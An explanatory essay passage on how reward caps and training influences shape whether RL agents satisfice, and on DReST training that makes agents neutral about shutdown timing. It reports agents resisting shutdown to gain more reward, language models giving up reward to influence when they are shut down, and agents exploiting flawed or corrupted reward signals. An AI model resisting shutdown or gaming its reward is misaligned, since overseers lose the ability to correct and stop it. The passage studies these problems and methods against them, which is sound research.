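An **entropy bonus** favors the wanderer. With the bonus, the optimal policy is equally likely to take any continuation after the tenth coin. This nearly matches Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer, except that the policy also gives some probability to failures, which the satisficer never chooses. The wanderer doesn't avoid surplus coins, so it will pick some up by accident.

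A KL penalty favors mixing the three policies in the same proportions as they appear among the reference policy's successes. When the penalty is small, the optimal policy closely matches a quantilizer that uses the reference policy as its base distribution and splits ties in proportion to it.

A small penalty per step favors the agent that stops. This agent is maximizing reward minus penalties, even though it seems to be satisficing. The house seller who calculates the best price to accept is maximizing in the same way.

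The details of such a cost matter. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, describes a length penalty that applies only to successful attempts longer than an allowance of N tokens. An attempt of *n* tokens earns

$$R=1-\alpha\ln(n/N)\qquad\text{for } n>N$$

and 1 if it stays within the allowance. An attempt twice as long as the allowance therefore loses 0.69α. The trainer discards groups in which every attempt has the same task result before it applies this penalty. Once every attempt succeeds, the penalty no longer has any effect, and even before that it doesn't distinguish between successes within the allowance. A step cost with these rules would favor the stopper only while some episodes still failed.

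**Plain policy gradient** does not always favor the same behavior. Before saturation, it tends to strengthen whichever successful behavior is already more common, as long as the agent commits to that behavior while failure is still possible. If one habit of picking up coins operates throughout the episode, the strengthened behavior will usually be collecting them. The resulting policy fits none of the three definitions, although the training run resembles Simon's search.

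**Drift** can favor any of the three. It makes the agent's behavior depend on its other training or on chance, so even an agent that drifted into stopping would not be satisficing.

### Four tests for a trained agent

One test is to raise the target from ten coins to fifteen, train the agent until it succeeds again, then lower the target back to ten and continue training. An agent that stopped at ten will fail at the higher target, so it learns to collect fifteen. Lowering the target causes no failures, so plain policy gradient should leave the agent at fifteen. If the screen shows the current target and the agent immediately returns to ten, its behavior is tracking the target.

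A simpler version of the test changes the displayed target without further training. An agent that learned to stop after a certain number of steps, or at a certain place on the map, would ignore the new number. The test is fair only if the trainer varied the target during training, since otherwise the agent would have had no reason to learn what the number means.

Another test is to offer surplus coins. If a pile of ten and a pile of twelve are equally close, both a maximizer and Simon's satisficer take the twelve, so that choice doesn't show that the agent will keep seeking more. If further coins require a detour, a maximizer of coins goes after them and Simon's satisficer leaves them. An agent that risks losing its first ten coins for an eleventh gives the strongest evidence that the cap didn't limit its desire for coins.

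Training agents with different random seeds shows whether variation in behavior comes from randomness within each agent or from differences between agents. Suppose ten trained agents stop in half of their episodes overall. Each might stop half the time, which would be a lack of preference in Thornley and colleagues' sense. Or five might always stop and five always collect, in which case the behavior depends on the seed. Researchers need enough runs to detect this dependence. If each seed were equally likely to produce an agent that always stops or one that always collects, five runs would all agree one time in 16, and ten runs one time in 512.

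The last test is to train two different starting models, a habitual collector and a habitual stopper, on the same capped reward. If they still differ after saturation, each has kept its starting habit. If they end up behaving alike, some influence in training has overridden those habits.

The influences should produce different results, assuming that each acts alone and has enough time to take effect:

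| Influence | Target lowered from 15 to 10 | New random seeds | Different starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Random totals of ten or more | Agents agree, each acting randomly | Little effect |
| KL penalty | Moves toward the reference's mix | Agents agree | Follows the new model if it is also the reference |
| Cost per step | Returns to ten | Agents agree | Little effect |
| Plain policy gradient | Stays near fifteen | Agents may differ if no habit starts well ahead | Often changes the result |
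| Random drift | Changes slowly in no fixed direction | Agents differ | Changes the point where drift begins |

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a gridworld in which one faulty tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, while one, two or four good tiles gave 0.9. In one setting, an ordinary Q-learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.923 but a true reward of 0.009. A quantilizing agent, which settled on a random tile above a reward threshold, observed about as much reward but earned much more true reward. Its results varied much more between runs, as one would expect if settling on a good tile or the faulty one depended on chance.

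Carey trained approximate quantilizers on three games by having them imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. The score was deliberately flawed. In the hopping task, it measured how far a robot leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximize it leaned forward and fell over. Across five seeds, the quantilizers performed better at the intended task than the maximizers in all three games. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 on the hopping task, did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Most of the protection against the flawed score therefore seems to have come from imitating humans rather than from selecting the highest-scoring demonstrations.

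In both studies, the researchers built the satisficing rule into the agent. Neither study trained an ordinary policy until it reliably earned the maximum of a capped reward and then offered it more. Brown and Young's maze experiments came closer to the surplus test because they offered trained agents choices between options that no reward had ranked.

### Training a chosen indifference with DReST

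A designer can reward indifference directly instead of hoping that a cap will produce it. Thornley and colleagues do this for the timing of shutdown. They want agents that have no preference between episodes of different lengths but still prefer more coins to fewer when the length is the same. The reason, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), is that agents often resist shutdown to gain more later, and an agent with no preference for longer episodes lacks that incentive.

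Their gridworlds contain coins and a button that delays the end of the episode. In the main example, an episode lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one. An agent trained with an ordinary reward therefore learns to press the button.

The alternative is called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent plays a series of episodes in the same gridworld and can't remember its earlier choices. In episode *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

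$$r=\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

Here *a* is the number of earlier episodes in the series with the same length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the highest total coin value possible at the chosen length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

Dividing by *m* makes the best short episode and the best long one both worth 1 before the discount, so they tie. Without the discount, the choice between them would depend on the same influences as the coin agent's choice after its tenth coin. The discount breaks the tie by lowering the reward for any length the agent has already chosen often.

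With λ = 0.9, two lengths and a series of 32 episodes, an agent that collects the best coins for whichever length it chooses earns a total reward of about 15.9 if it always chooses the same length. Choosing randomly with probabilities of 90% and 10% raises the expected total to 22.9, and even odds raise it to 32.7. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, about 32.9, but an agent that can't remember its previous choices can't alternate reliably.

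Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes expected total reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much coin value as possible at each. They measure *neutrality*, how evenly the agent chooses between lengths, as the entropy of that choice in bits. They measure *usefulness* as the expected share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

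They trained ten simple agents with each reward, for 131,072 episodes each. Average neutrality was 0.995 with DReST, about the entropy of a 54-to-46 split, and 0.199 with the ordinary reward, about the entropy of a 97-to-3 split. Average usefulness was 0.900 with DReST and 0.936 with the ordinary reward, and the two groups learned to collect coins about equally fast.

A designer may not know *m* exactly, so Thornley and colleagues also trained agents without dividing by it. One length led to a coin worth 1, and the other to a coin worth between 0.01 and 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, the entropy of an 89-to-11 split, for every value from 0.1 to 10. The discount can therefore still work when the estimate of *m* has large errors. However, the experiment changed the coin values before training and did not test a finished agent with new ones.

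Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the trained behavior carries over to new situations. They trained neural-network agents on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 variants of designs that never appeared in training. They also trained language models to choose among five courses of action in written versions of the task. The results on unseen tests were:

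| Training method | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, another policy-gradient method | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| RLOO, used for the language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

DReST agents trained with PPO were 11% more useful than agents trained with the ordinary reward, and those trained with A2C were 18% more useful. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting randomly made the DReST agents less likely to overfit the training gridworlds.

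An agent that chooses evenly between lengths may still resist shutdown. It might choose at random when it loses nothing either way, but give something up to make one length more likely. Thornley and colleagues compare this to letting a coin flip decide and then paying someone to bias the coin. They expect general training to remove such self-defeating behavior from capable agents, but call the argument somewhat speculative.

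Cullen and colleagues tested this by letting language models give something up to influence when shutdown happened, a situation that DReST training hadn't included. The average probability of making this sacrifice fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which it was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. These drops are large, but an agent with the intended preferences would never make the sacrifice, so the training only partly produced those preferences.

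If an agent trained with DReST starts choosing long episodes 60% of the time, its expected reward falls and training pushes it back toward even odds. A capped reward doesn't correct a stopper that becomes a collector.

DReST agents are not satisficers, however, because they collect as many coins as they can at whichever length they choose. A designer could apply the same method to the coin agent by discounting the reward for any total of ten or more that it had often reached before. This would train the agent to vary its surplus at random. To make it stop at ten, the designer would need to penalize extra coins instead.
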